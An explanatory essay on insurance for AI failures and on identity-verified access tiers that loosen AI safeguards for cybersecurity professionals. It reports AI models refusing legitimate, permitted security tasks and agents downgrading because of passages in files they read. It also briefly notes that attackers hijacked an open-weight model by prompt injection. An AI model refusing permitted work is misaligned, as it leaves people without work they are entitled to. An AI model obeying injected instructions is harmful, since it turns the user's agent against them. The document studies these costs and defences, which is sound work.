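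A few specialists offer cover that depends on how an AI system performs. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian startup, began selling policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla first tests a customer's system, and the policy pays for losses if the system later performs worse than it did in the test. The company's chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup from 2025, combines a safety standard for agents with audits and insurance, on the theory that safer agents should cost less to insure.

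Insurance premiums come close to putting a price on safeguards, but insurers will have to set them largely by judgment for some time. If a risk affects one customer in a hundred, an insurer will see few claims in its first few years, and each new model makes the old claims less relevant. Insurance also protects outsiders only as far as liability does, because insurers don't charge for harm that their customers can't be held liable for.

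### Fewer limits for identified customers

A provider can't tell from a dangerous request alone whether the customer has a legitimate purpose. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its systems and report the weaknesses, may type the same words as a criminal hacker. If the provider screens only the text of the request, it has to block both or help both. Verified access adds the missing information by having customers show who they are.

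Fable and Mythos, the open and restricted versions of Anthropic's strongest model, work this way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The provider has a reason to run the checks because they let it keep a blocked expert's business without lifting the safeguard for everyone else.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers for security work:

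| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analyzing malicious software, responding to attacks | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized break-in tests, writing attack code | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

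An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations applying for the Red Team tier must run background checks, and an in-house team needs evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government review applications for the Specialized tier together. No tier permits mass destruction of data, extortion or election interference. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse.

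OpenAI's equivalent, called Daybreak Access, has a Blue tier and a Red tier with fewer restrictions. Individuals go through government ID and bank-style identity checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that confirms their identity when they log in. If the key weren't required, a criminal could get around the identity checks by stealing an approved researcher's password.

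These requirements separate criminals from professionals only if they are more expensive for criminals to meet. Suppose an application takes a researcher three hours, worth $180, while a criminal would have to spend $2,000 on a false identity or a stolen account. A criminal who hoped to gain $500 from misuse would give up, but one planning a $50,000 theft would pay. Identity checks are therefore better at deterring petty misuse than serious crime, which is why both companies keep some safeguards after approval.

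### Whether verification keeps experts

The programmer in the earlier example lost 20 tasks a month to refusals, each worth $5. If those were security tasks and approval restored 80% of them, an application that cost $180 would pay for itself in a little over two months. Applying wouldn't be worthwhile for someone who runs into the safeguard twice a year, but that person also has little reason to switch to a competitor.

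AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, quotes a researcher who says Claude blocked them in the morning and the verification program approved them that afternoon. One self-reported success is weak evidence of how the average applicant fares. Red Team reviews were taking longer than two weeks in the autumn because so many organizations had applied, which is a better sign of demand, though the wait could also drive some applicants to a rival.

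When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, only about 40 organizations could use it, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By June, access had widened to roughly 200 organizations in more than fifteen countries. OpenAI planned from the start to admit more people, but it moved closer to Anthropic's position later in April, when it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders. Because both companies ask for identification, a security expert who dislikes showing it gains less by switching between them.

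Some customers treat approval as a selling point, so it works as a label for the customer. Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode told SecurityBrief that access through Anthropic's program would let its teams reason about attacks as deeply as an attacker. ArmorCode was promoting its own product, but a company would be unlikely to publicize a restriction it found humiliating.

Anthropic warns that verified members will still meet some refusals of work that their tier permits, and OpenAI gives a similar warning. OpenAI's Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but the stronger Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red access. Anthropic includes Mythos 5.2 in its lowest tier, so on this point its program gives a lone researcher more reason to stay.

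People outside the programs also trigger safeguards without asking for anything suspicious. According to an Anthropic help page, the checks on Fable 5 and 5.1 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and connected services. A programmer's agent might open an old security report and fall back to a weaker model because of a passage the programmer has never seen. Few of these users would think of themselves as security professionals or apply for an exemption.

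### Whom verification shuts out

Individuals can't get Anthropic's Red Team tier, however skilled they are, so a self-employed penetration tester has to work within the Defense tier or set up a firm. A new firm without a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a software flaw must wait until it has been registered for a year, and it must also employ at least two certified testers and produce evidence of recent work. Established firms meet these conditions easily, which gives them an advantage over newcomers that is unrelated to trustworthiness.

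Firms need a second approval to serve clients. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose staff use Claude and deliver a finished report, but not yet from firms that want to sell a security product in which customers can prompt the model. A firm selling such a product would have to build on a rival's model, however good its record.

OpenAI turns down anyone under 18 and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Its support staff can't overturn a rejection or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed access from some individual Blue members because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologized and invited them to apply again, but didn't promise to restore their access. For someone in the middle of a client's project, the risk of losing access may matter more than the original application.

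Approval for security work doesn't change the biology safeguards, so biologists have a separate program. In its announcement of Fable 5.2, Anthropic invites organizations to apply, which suits a university laboratory better than an individual such as a retired virologist. No such program covers people who object on principle to showing identification, as Marble did.

Many of those excluded can use an open-weight model, though in cybersecurity these models are about half a year behind the leading closed ones. They would also lose some protection against prompt injection. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers were far more likely to use it to take control of Kimi K3.1 Pro than of the leading closed models. Security researchers routinely open files written by attackers, so they have more reason than most people to want an agent that is hard to hijack.
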